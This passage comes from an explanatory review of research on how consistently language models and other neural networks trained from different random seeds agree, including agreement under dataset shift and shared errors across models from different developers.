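where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa ended at about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

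Agreement had peaked earlier, at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when accuracy had only begun to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is. Every run can learn this crude rule quickly from the same text.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Runs with different seeds rapidly became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Runs agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as one would expect if agreement depends on how many relevant examples the training text contains.

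Differences between pretraining runs can also affect what a model learns during fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used the ten runs at two of these sizes. It fine-tuned each model on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. It then tested whether the model could name the country a person lives in, for people whose two facts had never appeared together during training. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds for models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. The smaller models may all have been too weak to differ much, so the wider range among the larger ones doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are less consistent.

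The worst of the smaller models scored 22.2%. Training it to match the internal features of a model from a better seed raised its score to 40.3%, higher than any of the ten models had scored with ordinary fine-tuning. So neither the architecture nor its size caused the poor result.

Other comparisons of scale also give mixed results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.8 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), language models trained from three seeds mostly scored similarly on grammar tests, and the largest gaps tended to be on constructions the models had learned poorly.

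Much larger models can still vary between fine-tuning runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect they had measured from the data or training method. The weakest run did much worse on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. But all three runs almost always reasoned in Greek, which the original models never did. The seed had little effect on the language because the training examples showed directly which one to use.

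None of these studies varied the breadth of pretraining while keeping model size fixed, so they can't show whether broader data would narrow the spread. McCoy and colleagues expected training sets covering more kinds of sentence to help by leaving fewer solutions that ignore some part of grammar.

### Agreement under shift

For many natural shifts, agreement between networks falls in a regular way. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 pairs of original and shifted datasets. They converted each rate of agreement to a scale given by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. On that scale, agreement on the shifted data was often almost exactly a linear function of agreement on the original data:

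Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239. Two networks that agree on 95% of the original test photographs should therefore agree on about 88% of the foggy ones, and two that agree on 90% should agree on about 81%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between pairs, which included networks with different architectures.

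Accuracy followed nearly the same line. Where both relations held, Baek and colleagues could estimate accuracy on the shifted data to within about two points without any labels, which extends the use of disagreement as a measure of test error. But the line accounted for only 23% of the variation in agreement on Camelyon17 and 42% on photographs from wildlife cameras. In both cases, accuracy on the original data also predicted accuracy on the shifted data poorly. A close fit shows that, for a given shift, networks with similar scores on the original data behave similarly on the new data. Camelyon17 is a clear exception, and its results also varied widely between seeds.

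Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Sharing a base architecture raised this rate by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models still shared more errors after allowing for these links. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the shared errors, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 42% and 13%.

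Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model rates highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model from a group of 20, about 20% got none. Shared errors account for only part of that figure, because some firms happened to use the same model and good models should reject some of the same unsuitable applicants.
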